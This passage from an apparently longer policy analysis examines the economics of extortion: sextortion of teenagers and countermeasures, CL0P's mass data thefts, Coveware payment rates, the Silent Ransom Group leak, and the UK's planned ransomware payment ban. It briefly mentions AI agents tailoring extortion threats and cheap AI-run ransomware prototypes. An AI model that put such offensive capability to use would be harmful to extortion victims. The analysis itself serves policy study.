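NCMEC advises children to get help before deciding whether to pay or comply. If the advice works, it lowers the payment rate, but nobody has published a comparison of payment rates between teenagers who had heard it and those who hadn't. The available figures measure activity such as reporting. Young people's reports to Report Remove rose by 77% after the IWF's Think Before You Share campaign, according to IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards*. The increase could mean that more victims sought help or that there were more victims.

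Two free services try to make the threat worthless by blocking the picture. NCMEC runs Take It Down for people whose pictures date from before they turned 18, and the IWF runs Report Remove with the helpline Childline. Both create a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the picture and share the hash with online platforms. The platforms can then detect copies and block the picture before the criminal has posted it anywhere. Police Professional's *Child sexual extortion cases in the UK soar by 70%* describes this as a way to neutralize the threat.

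People sent more than 130,000 requests to Take It Down in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos. Report Remove produced hashes for 2,963 illegal images and 509 videos. These numbers measure use of the services, but not how many uploads the platforms blocked or whether any blackmailer gave up.

Matching has three main gaps. First, platforms take part voluntarily. Only 78 companies used NCMEC's separate list of confirmed abuse images at the end of 2025, though more than 2,000 had registered to send reports to NCMEC. Second, platforms can't check pictures in end-to-end encrypted chats unless the check runs on the user's device. Third, a hash identifies a particular picture. A blackmailer with only one real photo runs out of material once platforms block it, but one who makes fakes with AI can generate a new picture with a new hash at any time.

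Besides figures on its own activity, NCMEC publishes one result, the time platforms take to remove images and videos after a notice. In 2025 it sent platforms more than 172,000 notices about child abuse images and related content, and removal took an average of 2.6 days. Removal matters to a victim whose picture is online, but 2.6 days is slow compared with blackmail that may be over within hours.

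### Laws against fake nudes

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 (separate from NCMEC's service of the same name) makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The deadline is shorter than the 2.6-day average, but the blackmailer earns money from the threat before publication, and removal comes only afterward. A guarantee of quick removal could still make a victim less willing to pay. It would help most against public posts and least against pictures sent to a victim's relatives. The criminal penalties increase the blackmailer's risk only if the police can identify and arrest someone who is often in another country. No published evidence yet shows that the law has changed how many victims pay.

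Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into nude ones. The ban is only days old, too new for data on its effects.

The app ban may do more to reduce bullying than extortion. NCMEC is tracking cases across the United States in which people, often classmates, use such apps to make and spread fake nudes. A teenager who acts on impulse may give up if the app disappears from the usual places, but a professional blackmailer has more reason to look for a replacement and can run an open-weight image model without any app. The ban makes extortion slightly harder for him, and it may have no effect on someone in Lagos who threatens a boy in Canada.

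### Closing accounts and blocking payments

On December 4, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it had removed over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months, working with law enforcement. The accounts had suspected links to groups in Nigeria and Ivory Coast, according to CP24's *Meta removes 1.8 million ‘sextortion’ accounts from Nigeria, Ivory Coast* (2026). The company also removed another 59,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts connected to three Nigerian networks, as Jornal de Brasília's *Meta exclui 1,8 milhão de contas vinculadas a extorsão sexual na África* (2026) reports. An earlier Instagram operation in Nigeria had removed 63,000, according to Parent Zone's *What is ‘sextortion’ and why are young people concerned about it?*

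The increase could mean that Meta has become better at finding blackmailers, that blackmailers are opening more accounts, or both. At the 2026 pace, NCMEC receives 15,000 to 17,000 reports of financial sextortion in three months, so Meta removed more than a hundred accounts for each report. The comparison is loose, since the accounts may also target adults and many victims never report, but it suggests that blackmailers can replace accounts cheaply. If a new account takes $1 worth of time to open and the blackmailer loses one for every ten people approached, removals add only 10 cents to the cost per person. Removing accounts before they contact anyone would hurt blackmailers far more.

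A platform's design may matter more than the number of accounts it closes. In 2025 TikTok began letting users exchange images in direct messages. Reports of financial sextortion on TikTok then rose sharply, according to Canadian tipline data that Kinetz examined. This before-and-after comparison comes closer to measuring harm than a count of closed accounts does. But some blackmailers may have moved from other platforms, so it doesn't show that the total number of victims rose. TikTok said that it reminds users to share images only with people they trust, and that its lack of end-to-end encryption makes it less attractive to criminals.

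Payment companies also have a chance to stop the crime, because the victim still has to get money across a border. Kinetz found that blackmailers use gift cards and PayPal accounts held by money mules, who receive money and pass it on. AP identified three such accounts, which PayPal said it had deleted shortly after they were created.

A blocked transfer directly reduces the blackmailer's income, and a delay gives the victim time to tell someone. Payment companies could measure the effect fairly easily by counting blocked transfers and checking whether the victims later paid another way. The three deleted accounts provide little evidence of either. Small extortion payments are hard to detect, since a teenager who buys a $100 gift card looks like any other customer.

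### Arrests

Haberler's *Meta'dan cinsel şantaj çetelerine darbe!* (2026) cites the US Justice Department as saying that dozens of people have been arrested or sentenced in cases linked to children's deaths. EconoTimes' *Meta Removed 1.8 Million Suspected Sextortion Accounts in West Africa* (2026) reports that a separate operation in West Africa led to 28 arrests and the rescue of 117 people. These figures also measure enforcement activity. To show deterrence, the police would need evidence that the people they arrested, or others like them, approached fewer victims afterward.

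Even a small risk of arrest could matter when each target brings in so little. Suppose a blackmailer has a one in 10,000 chance of being arrested for each person approached, and an arrest would cost the blackmailer $50,000. The expected penalty is $5 per person. In the earlier example, the manual blackmailer's profit of $3.00 per person would become a loss of $2.00, while the automated one would still make $3.70. A blackmailer who approached 1,000 people would face about a 10% chance of arrest.

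The real risk is probably lower for most blackmailers, because the police solve few of these crimes. In June 2026 the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation had four agents assigned to such cases, and they were trying to identify and find more than 150 child victims in the state, according to TBI (2026).

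## Refusing to pay: the CL0P mass data thefts

Companies have more help than teenagers in deciding whether to pay an extortionist, and most now refuse. The ransomware group CL0P has tested that refusal on an unusually large scale. In five campaigns between 2021 and 2025, it stole data from many organizations at once and demanded money from each, without encrypting anything.

Coveware, which helps extortion victims respond and is owned by the backup software company Veeam, described CL0P's method in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). CL0P buys a zero-day exploit, a way to attack a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, for a product that many companies use to store or transfer files. It copies data from as many of those companies as it can before anyone notices, then sends its demands.

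CL0P made each attack very cheap without AI by using each exploit against many victims. The exploit for the first campaign reportedly traded for a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, an exploit costs $3,000 per victim in a campaign with 100 victims and $120 in one with 2,500. The $120 is less than the $168 median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the Zero Energy test, though it leaves out the work of sorting data and negotiating.

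CL0P's victims were in a better position to refuse to pay than an AI agent's victims might be. They faced much the same threat at the same time, so lawyers could give many of them the same advice, and a company named alongside 2,000 others attracts less attention. An AI agent, by contrast, can read each victim's files and write a threat specific to that victim.

### Five campaigns and their payers

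Multiplying Coveware's estimated payment rates by the number of organizations affected gives a rough number of payers.

| Campaign | Organizations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | 100 or more | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | No payments recorded | None known |
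| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | No figure, but among the lowest | Unknown |

The payment rate fell by 90% between Accellion and MOVEit, yet the number of payers probably doubled because MOVEit exposed many more organizations. Refusal reduced the number of payers only when the payment rate came close to zero, as it apparently did with Cleo.

Coveware thinks CL0P earned tens of millions of dollars from the Accellion thefts. If 25 victims paid a total of $20 million, the average payment was $800,000, and a single payment would have covered a $300,000 exploit. One payer among 100 victims is a payment rate of 1%, but one among 2,500 is only 0.04%, so an attacker with that many victims can profit even when the defense looks completely successful. Coveware has not estimated CL0P's income from MOVEit. More victims paid in that campaign, but smaller payments could have offset the increase.

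The estimates are rough because Coveware bases them on its own cases and the MOVEit total includes organizations affected only indirectly, such as those whose data was held by a supplier. Some of these organizations may never have received their own demand. If so, the payment rate among those that did was higher than 2.5%.

The zero payment rate for Cleo is also less certain than it looks, because Coveware has not published how many Cleo cases it handled. If it handled 20 and none of those victims paid, the true payment rate could still have been as high as 14% at 95% confidence, or about 42 of 300 victims. CL0P later ran a fifth campaign, which suggests that it had earned something from Cleo or expected Oracle's customers to have more valuable data.

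### Why victims stopped buying silence

Victims in two of the campaigns had special reasons to refuse to pay. Many MOVEit victims could determine on their own what CL0P had taken, so they did not need CL0P to tell them. The data stolen through Cleo turned out not to be very sensitive.

Neither reason applied to the Oracle campaign, where victims generally could not work out what CL0P had stolen and the software often held sensitive business records. In 2021 those conditions would have favored the extortionist, but Coveware saw some of the lowest victim engagement of any CL0P campaign. The Oracle campaign is the best evidence that companies had changed their minds about what they would get by paying.

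Their reasoning can be written as a simple comparison. Let H be the extra harm that publication would cause, beyond the harm the theft has already done. Let m be the chance that the data comes out if the victim refuses, and n the chance that it comes out even if the victim pays. A victim who compares average costs pays a ransom R only when

R ≤ (m − n)·H

If H is $500,000 and m is 60%, the victim would pay up to $250,000 when n is 10%, but only up to $100,000 when n is 40%. These figures are invented, but companies have learned that n is higher than they thought and that H is often lower.

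H is lower because the victim bears much of the cost of a breach whether or not it pays. A company usually still has to notify regulators and the people whose data was stolen, and Coveware has found that paying does not meaningfully reduce the risk of lawsuits. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune, the St. Paul law firm Jeff Anderson & Associates, which represents victims of clergy sexual abuse, paid hackers to keep client data private but still had to notify 1,184 clients and file a report with California regulators.

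The chance n is higher because victims still cannot verify deletion, and police found in 2024 that the ransomware group LockBit had kept data that victims had paid it to delete.

Engaging with the criminals is also risky. Coveware warns that extortionists now harass victims who do, including by "swatting" executives (making a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home). Many victims of recent mass thefts have therefore not replied, including customers of the data storage company Snowflake, whose data criminals stole in 2024, and companies whose sales records were stolen in 2025 in attacks largely attributed to ShinyHunters.

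### Secrets that came out after payment

Two cases in 2026 gave victims more reasons to doubt a promise not to release stolen data. In June a new group called Icarus broke into Klue, a market intelligence company, and stole data that Klue managed for its customers, including price quotes and sales notes. On June 24, Klue told its customers that it was in contact with Icarus, and that Icarus had said it was taking steps to delete the data.

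Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) states that someone purportedly paid a ransom for this. Another criminal group then turned out to have names and samples of data from Klue's customers, and also demanded money. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), reports had emerged that someone had broken into Icarus itself.

The exact sequence is uncertain, but the case shows that even a group that has a good reputation and wants to keep its word cannot do so if another criminal has already copied the data.

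The second case involves the Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, which steals data mainly from US law firms. The FBI warned in *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) that the group poses as IT support by phone and email, and sometimes sends someone to the victim's office to access a computer.

In early October 2026, an unknown person published thousands of the Silent Ransom Group's internal messages, dated from August 2025 to September 2026. Coveware reported in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that the leak included the names of several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret. These victims lost that secrecy even though the group had not chosen to expose them.

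*Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes a law firm whose representative told the group that the firm's executives had authorized $1 million but wanted proof that the group would destroy every copy. The representative cited LockBit's failure to delete data. Knowing this risk gave the firm a reason to offer less but did not make it refuse to pay.

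### The law firms that paid

The same leak is the best evidence that data extortion still pays. The group tracked its victims like sales prospects, in stages labeled "chat", "offer", "contract" and "gold". About 50 organizations appear in the records, and the settlements marked "gold" total roughly $200 million. In one negotiation, an opening offer of $100,000 grew to a $6 million contract.

*Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) gives the more precise figures of $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, an average of about $7.7 million per firm. If the group made demands of 50 organizations and 27 paid, the payment rate was 54%. The true rate was probably lower, since targets that never replied may not have entered the records.

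These are the group's own numbers, but other evidence partly supports them. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, linked addresses in the leak to known extortions by the group, though it could not confirm the total. Coveware had already attributed a jump in the average ransom between April and June 2026 largely to the group's attacks on law firms. Legal Cheek's *Weil reportedly pays up to $20 million after hackers steal client data* (2026) relays a report that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $18 million to $20 million within three days of the demand. The firm has not said whether it paid.

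The group reportedly demanded $13 million from the law firm Jones Day, and Cyber Daily's *Multiple ransomware groups claim hack of legal giant Jones Day* (2026) found no evidence that the firm had paid. Jones Day said the hackers had accessed a limited number of old files belonging to 10 clients, and it notified those clients.

These firms probably differ from most of CL0P's victims in H, the extra harm from publication. A law firm's clients pay for confidentiality, so they may leave if privileged documents are released, even after the firm has notified everyone. If H is $50 million, a payment that reduces the chance of publication by 20 percentage points is worth up to $10 million, so a firm could decide to pay even if it fully accepts that criminals often lie.

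The group's methods were expensive. It recruited people in the United States through Telegram ads, paid for forged identity documents, and found only about one recruit in ten usable. But an average payment of $7.7 million can cover the expense of many failed attempts. CL0P sent thousands of victims a generic threat, while the Silent Ransom Group may have earned more by finding a few dozen with something very damaging to lose. AI models could help other criminals do this more cheaply. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, a 2026 report by Chainalysis, quotes the incident response firm Arete as saying that some groups already analyze stolen data to make their threats more specific.

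### A falling payment rate and a volatile income

Across extortion cases more widely, victims also often refuse to pay and occasionally pay huge sums. About 85% of the victims in Coveware's cases paid in 2019, according to *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*. The share was down to 28% by early 2024, rose to 36% that spring, then fell to a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026.

Victims of data theft alone paid even less often. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that 19% of them paid in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 23% of all victims. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of victims of data theft alone paid. Their payment rate and the overall rate both rose slightly the next quarter, when nearly 80% of cases ended without a payment. Coveware considers the rise normal variation.

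Multiplying Coveware's payment rate by its average payment gives the average income from each case, including the cases where the victim paid nothing.

| Quarter | Payment rate | Median payment | Average payment | Average income per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 32% | $200,000 | $479,237 | $153,000 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 26% | About $400,000 | About $1.1 million | About $290,000 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 23% | $140,000 | $376,941 | $87,000 |
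| Oct–Dec 2025 | 20% | $325,000 | $591,988 | $118,000 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 23% | $300,750 | $680,081 | $156,000 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 | $357,000 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 | About $210,000 |

The quarter with the lowest payment rate had the highest income per case. The median payment halved that quarter, but a few very large payments raised the average. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) had already noted that sophisticated groups were succeeding against large enterprises with data theft alone. Most extortionists probably did not share in this income, but the table does not show that the expected income from an attack has fallen along with the payment rate.

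Attackers can also make a profit when many victims refuse to pay, because their costs are low. In 2024 Coveware recalled an earlier analysis in which profit margins could approach or exceed 90%. At a 90% margin, costs are a tenth of income, so attackers would break even if the payment rate fell to a tenth of its actual level and ransoms and costs stayed the same. The break-even rate would be 8.5% if 85% of victims paid, or 3.2% if 32% did, both well below 19%.

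Since that analysis, better defenses have raised some of attackers' costs by making them spend more time and bring in more specialists, but access to victims' networks has become cheaper. Its average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to data from the company Darkweb IQ that Chainalysis published. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to oversupply, automation and AI-assisted tools. Cheaper access means an attacker can tolerate more victims refusing to pay, although access that gives extensive control over a company's systems still sells at a premium.

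### Total payments and claimed victims

Chainalysis has estimated total ransomware payments at $1.23 billion in 2023, $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. US government data also shows a large fall in 2024. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, collects reports of ransomware payments from financial institutions. Its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. The number of incidents fell by only 2%, so the decline came almost entirely from smaller or fewer payments per incident.

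The further fall in 2025 may not be real, because Chainalysis finds more payments as it identifies more criminals' addresses. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the company expects its 2025 figure to rise to about $900 million. The first estimates for the two years were almost the same, at $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025.

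The leaked law firm settlements could make payments in 2026 look very different. If the Silent Ransom Group really collected $207 million in six months, that is about a quarter of Chainalysis's current total for all groups in 2025.

Payments held steady in 2025 while the number of victims claimed on leak sites rose 50% to a record. If payments reach $900 million, the income per claimed victim will have fallen by about a third. Claims kept growing in early 2026. The security company ReliaQuest counted 2,638 leak-site posts in the first quarter, up from 2,161 a year earlier, according to Security Point Break's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 22% in Q1 2026, Report* (2026).

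A leak site mostly lists victims who have not paid, so its count rises when more victims refuse. For example, if a group attacks 100 victims and the payment rate falls from 50% to 25%, it would list 75 victims instead of 50, with no increase in attacks.

How much of the 2025 increase this explains depends on the payment rate. Coveware's quarterly rates averaged about 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, which would raise refusals per attack by only 9%. Chainalysis found a far steeper fall, from 63.8% to 28.8%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. At those rates, refusals per attack would nearly double, more than enough to explain the whole increase. Coveware's rates are the better guide because the company sees directly whether each client pays, so attacks probably did become more common.

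False claims also inflate the count. Arete told Chainalysis that in 2025 several groups reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. New groups have a reason to do this, since a long list of victims makes them look established. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) found more new groups entering the market than ever before.

### Who is missing from the figures

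Each organization that publishes ransom figures sees a different group of payers, and the typical payment varies accordingly.

| Source | Payments covered | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Cryptocurrency transfers it identified in 2025 | $59,556 |
| FinCEN | Transactions that financial institutions reported for 2024 | $155,257 |
| Coveware | Its own cases, October–December 2025 | $325,000 |
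| Palo Alto Networks | Its own cases in 2025 | $500,000 |
| Sophos | Its 2026 survey | $769,000 |

The highest median is nearly 13 times the lowest. Chainalysis can detect a $5,000 payment by a small shop, which is unlikely to hire a professional negotiator. Chainalysis's median rose more than fourfold in a year, from $12,738, so the mix of victims may have changed a lot. In the survey for Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the median payment exceeded the median demand of $698,000. This can happen if organizations that faced larger demands were more likely to pay or to report what they paid.

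Coveware's payment rate comes from its own cases, which its owner, Veeam, acknowledges are not a representative sample of the market. The rate could be too high because it misses companies that throw away the ransom note without asking for help, or too low because it misses those that pay quickly and quietly. Coveware also advises its clients to start from a position of not paying, and Veeam benefits if companies spend money on backups rather than ransoms.

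FinCEN's reports cannot correct for this. Only 176 of its 7,395 reports concerned incidents where the victim paid nothing, because financial institutions mostly learn about an attack when money moves. The totals also include attempted payments.

A change in the mix of attacks can lower the overall payment rate even if no victim behaves differently. Suppose 25% of victims pay when the attacker encrypts their data and 15% pay when the attacker only steals it. If theft-only attacks grow from 30% to 60% of cases, the overall rate falls from 22% to 19%. But this cannot explain the whole decline, since payments for theft-only attacks also became rarer, and CL0P used the same kind of attack in all five campaigns.

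The trend toward refusal is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. Coveware's method has a similar bias each year, and a modest change in its clients could not explain a fall from 85% to about 20%. It is much harder to say how many victims pay worldwide, or whether extortionists' total income is now falling.

### Has encryption come back?

In February 2026, Coveware predicted that extortionists might return to encrypting data because victims pay more readily for a working decryption key than for a promise not to publish stolen data. A company that cannot operate also has less time to hold out.

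The forecast has not come true so far. Coveware saw encryption or other disruption in 58% of its cases in the first quarter of 2026 and 42% in the second. In October it described a decisive shift toward pure data theft in the third quarter, but it repeated a weaker form of the prediction, that some groups might go back to simpler, more predictable tactics.

The percentages for encryption are uncertain because attackers often destroy the evidence. In the third quarter of 2025, Coveware's investigators observed disruption in 47% of cases but confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten. Companies also disagree about how common encryption is. Palo Alto Networks found it in 78% of its 2025 cases, while PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported that more than two-thirds of the attacks the insurer Resilience saw in the second half of 2025 relied on data theft instead. Coveware's account of the past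 two quarters still indicates a shift away from encryption.

Attackers may have good reasons to forgo encryption even though its victims pay more often. In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of all victims in Coveware's cases paid, compared with 15% of those who suffered only data theft. If 42% of cases involved encryption and the rest were data theft alone, about 25% of the encryption victims paid. If the share with encryption was 90%, about 19% did. So encryption raised the chance of payment by roughly 4 to 10 percentage points.

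For an extortionist who keeps $90,000 of each payment, as in the earlier examples, that advantage is worth between $4,000 and $9,000 per target. Encryption is worthwhile only if it costs less than this, counting the income lost when it sets off an alarm and defenders stop the attack. Veeam notes that encryption uses a lot of computing power and can trigger alerts, while data theft can blend in with normal network traffic.

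AI could change this calculation by making encryption cheaper. The Ransomware 3.0 prototype encrypted files for less than a dollar per run, and JadePuffer's operator improved its ransomware within weeks. If agents can reliably encrypt a network without alerting its defenders, Coveware's prediction could still come true.

Coveware's expectation that extortionists would run smaller operations to save money and reduce risk has held up better. The group Akira accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later no group had more than 6%. Smaller operations have lower fixed costs, so they can survive on fewer payments. They also have less of a reputation to protect, which gives victims another reason to doubt their promises.

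## Banning payments: the United Kingdom's plan

Most of CL0P's recent victims refused to pay, but organizations with more to lose, such as law firms, still sometimes pay millions. A payment ban removes that choice. After several years of work on the idea, the UK government opened a public consultation on a ban in January 2025. The ban had not become law by early December 2026.

### From proposal to bill

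In July 2025 the interior ministry set out its plan in the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). It had three parts:

- a payment ban for public bodies, including local councils, and for regulated operators of critical infrastructure
- a duty on all other victims to tell the government before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions or terrorism-finance law
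- a duty to report attacks within 72 hours, with a fuller report within 28 days

Under the second measure, victims could decide whether to pay if officials did not block the payment. They would receive proof that they had notified the government, which they could show to the broker handling the payment.

The government committed to the ban on December 3, 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026), but the plan was narrower than the earlier proposals. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) compares the two.

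| Measure | Plan in July 2025 | Plan in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ban | Public bodies and regulated critical infrastructure | Still public bodies and critical infrastructure, with no public list of infrastructure operators |
| Notice before paying | All other victims | Not mentioned; victims disclose payments only afterward |
| Attack reports | Scope undecided | Medium and large organizations only |

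The ban will also cover extortion that involves only stolen data, and organizations that break it will face penalties including fines, according to a BBC report cited in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026).

The ban and the reporting duty are due to go into the National Security Bill, which Parliament has yet to pass. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, announced the bill but did not mention the ban. In June, Computer Weekly took the omission as a sign that the idea had lost momentum. For now, government policy forbids using central government funds to pay ransoms, but doing so is not a criminal or civil offense.

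### What respondents thought and what the government counted

The Home Office received 273 responses to its consultation in early 2025, of which 233 followed its survey format.

| Proposal | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Ban payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure | 72% | 23% |
| Include their suppliers in the ban | 62% | 27% |
| Widen the ban or apply it to everyone | 50% | 37% |
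| Require notice from everyone outside the ban | 47% | 44% |
| Allow exceptions to the ban | 43% | 40% |

More respondents expected the ban to reduce criminals' income (68%) than to deter attacks on the organizations it covers (60%). Only 54% of those answering for an organization expected it to deter attacks. People chose whether to take part, so the results reflect the opinions of interested parties rather than the public, and they don't measure whether a ban works.

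The government's estimates are little evidence of whether the ban works either. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) put the cost of the targeted ban at £2.1 million over ten years, compared with £5.3 million for a ban on everyone and £18.3 million for requiring notice before payment. Nearly all of the £2.1 million is for running the scheme, a cost the assessment based loosely on the budget of an existing crime-reporting service. Another £10,000 is for staff at infrastructure companies to read 1,000 words of guidance.

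The estimate leaves out the extra expense of recovering without a decryption key, which could be the largest cost. The Home Office also did not put a monetary value on the benefits, because it could not predict how criminals would react. Redcar and Cleveland council estimated that it lost about £8.7 million from a 2020 attack, so preventing one such attack would save about four times the ban's official cost. But if one council lost an extra £2.1 million because it couldn't buy a key, the ban's cost would double.

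The Home Office tested whether the benefit of a larger package could cover its cost of up to £29.3 million. The package combined a payment ban for everyone, notice before payment, and universal reporting. The benefit was a lower risk of a hypothetical attack on the electricity grid in the south and east of the country, which the Home Office assumed had a 1% chance of happening each year. Reducing that risk by 5% would cover the cost, but reducing it by 1% would not.

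The result depends on which disaster the assessment considers. It also estimated that halving the risk of another attack like WannaCry, which disrupted the National Health Service (NHS) in 2017, would save £4.6 million, less than a sixth of the package's cost. The grid scenario covered cyberattacks in general, and a ban on ransom payments would not deter an attacker who wanted to cause a blackout rather than make money.

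Industry research cited in the assessment suggests that paying saves victims little. In 2023, an attack cost organizations that paid an average of $5.06 million, excluding the ransom, and those that refused $5.17 million. But victims without usable backups are probably more likely to pay, and they might have lost far more by refusing, so the small average difference doesn't show that a ban would cost them little.

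### How a ban makes refusal credible

In the deterrence game of Cartwright and colleagues, a promise not to pay stops being credible once the files are locked. A ban tries to make the promise credible by attaching a penalty to payment. Let V be what the victim would save by getting the key, R the ransom, d the chance that the authorities discover a payment, and F the fine. A victim who considers only these costs obeys the ban when

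V ≤ R + d·F

In the first section's example, a company would lose $400,000 by rebuilding its systems but could buy a key for $150,000. To make refusal cheaper, the fine has to be at least $500,000 if the authorities discover half of all payments, and at least $2.5 million if they discover one in ten. The extortionist can respond by cutting the ransom to $50,000, which would raise the necessary fines to $700,000 and $3.5 million.

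Lighter penalties would probably be enough to make public bodies comply, because the officials who decide whether to pay gain nothing personally from a secret payment and would have to hide it from auditors. However, fining a hospital or council takes money from the public services that the ban is meant to protect. Penalizing the individuals responsible would avoid this problem, but some respondents objected that this would punish victims who had acted under pressure.

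A ban can deter only attackers who know that it applies. Anyone can recognize a British school or council, but for security reasons the government will not publish its list of critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson did not answer when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. The government will notify the operators privately. An attacker might find the notice among stolen files, but only after breaking in.

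Enforcement depends partly on the companies that help victims buy cryptocurrency. The Home Office expects most reputable brokers to refuse illegal payments. Payments to criminals under sanctions are already illegal, but the authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026. Mandatory attack reports would help investigators know where to look for payments.

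The dropped duty to notify officials before paying would have given them a chance to stop a payment, while a report afterward can only help them investigate it. Even the 72-hour deadline for reporting an attack may be too late to stop one, because GTG-2002's ransom notes gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. But prior notice would have forced officials to decide within hours whether to let a desperate company pay. The Home Office also expected criminals to adjust their deadlines to fit the rules.

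Organizations banned from paying also need another way to recover. In the consultation, 79% of respondents said support tailored to the victim would help organizations comply with the ban. The Cabinet Office says £90 million will support the ban, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban does not cover. The government has separately set aside £154 million for national cyber defenses, though it has not said how much of that would help a hospital or council rebuild after an attack.

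Skilled help may be as scarce as money. *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank, argues that Britain needs a network of accredited specialists who can work with government and move as fast as the criminals.

### Attackers who do not choose their victims

A common objection is that most extortionists don't select targets by country or sector, so a British rule won't affect whom they attack. RUSI's *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* describes a February 2025 workshop where experts discussed the plan. One participant argued that criminals are unlikely to know precisely how Britain defines critical infrastructure. Zorz reports that participants also thought UK organizations made up less than a tenth of ransomware victims worldwide.

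If attackers ignore the ban, it barely reduces their income. Suppose that 5% of a group's victims are British, that the ban covers a quarter of those, and that 25% of all victims would otherwise pay. Even if every covered victim obeys the ban, the group's overall payment rate falls only from 25% to 24.7%.

Critics warn that a partial ban will push attackers toward private companies that can still pay. The Home Office considers this risk low, again because attacks are opportunistic. That reply weakens its own case for deterrence, because attackers who can't or don't distinguish between victims will keep attacking hospitals even after a ban.

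Criminals usually choose whom to extort only after they have gained access. Even if a ban had no effect on the first break-in, it could therefore persuade a criminal to move on from a school to another victim. This would protect the school from having its files encrypted, though the criminal might still sell the access or steal data.

A ban that works this way may not reduce criminals' income. Suppose an affiliate has time to extort 20 organizations, a quarter of victims pay, and the affiliate earns $90,000 from each payment. Before the ban, four of the 20 are public bodies.

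| Affiliate's response to the ban | Public bodies attacked | Private firms attacked | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 4 | 16 | $450,000 |
| Ignores the ban | 4 | 16 | $360,000 |
| Replaces public bodies with private firms | 0 | 20 | $450,000 |

*All figures are invented, and the public bodies obey the ban.*

Affiliates who keep attacking public bodies despite the ban lose money but still do harm. If they switch to victims the ban doesn't cover, public bodies are spared but the affiliates lose no income. The Home Office argues that this displacement would still be worthwhile, because an attack on an ordinary company does less harm to the country than one on a hospital or power station. That is a good reason to protect critical services, but protecting them is a different aim from making extortion unprofitable. Attackers may also move to victims in other countries, which reduces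 harm in Britain but not worldwide.

### Secret payments, hospitals and small firms

Some victims might pay secretly, and fear of punishment could stop them from asking the police for help. Respondents to the consultation pointed out that a company headquartered abroad might pay through a foreign branch. A supplier outside the ban could pay on behalf of the public body whose data it holds. Including suppliers would close that gap but extend the ban to many small companies. The government has not decided whether to include them.

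Hospitals are the hardest case for a payment ban. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs pathology services for the NHS, led two London hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. CPO Magazine reports that an investigation linked at least one patient's death to the attack, with delayed blood test results a contributing factor.

The death shows how dangerous such an attack can be, but not that paying a ransom would have saved the patient. Blood tests stop when the systems fail, and restoring a large network takes time even with a working decryption key. Still, a key could shorten the disruption in some cases, and a hospital under a ban could not buy one.

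Respondents split almost evenly on whether to allow exceptions to the ban, and supporters mostly cited critical services, national security and danger to life. An exception only for threats to life would give attackers a reason to make their attacks more dangerous. Requiring a senior official's approval would limit how often a hospital could pay, but attackers would still learn from each approval that a dangerous enough attack can lead to payment.

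Banks have raised a similar objection. The Institute of International Finance, an industry association, told the Home Office that victims usually pay only as a last resort, and that banning payments by infrastructure operators could cause serious problems for financial institutions and their customers (IIF, 2025). Its members have an interest in opposing the ban, since they would have to obey it and might also have to block other organizations' payments, but their customers could still suffer losses.

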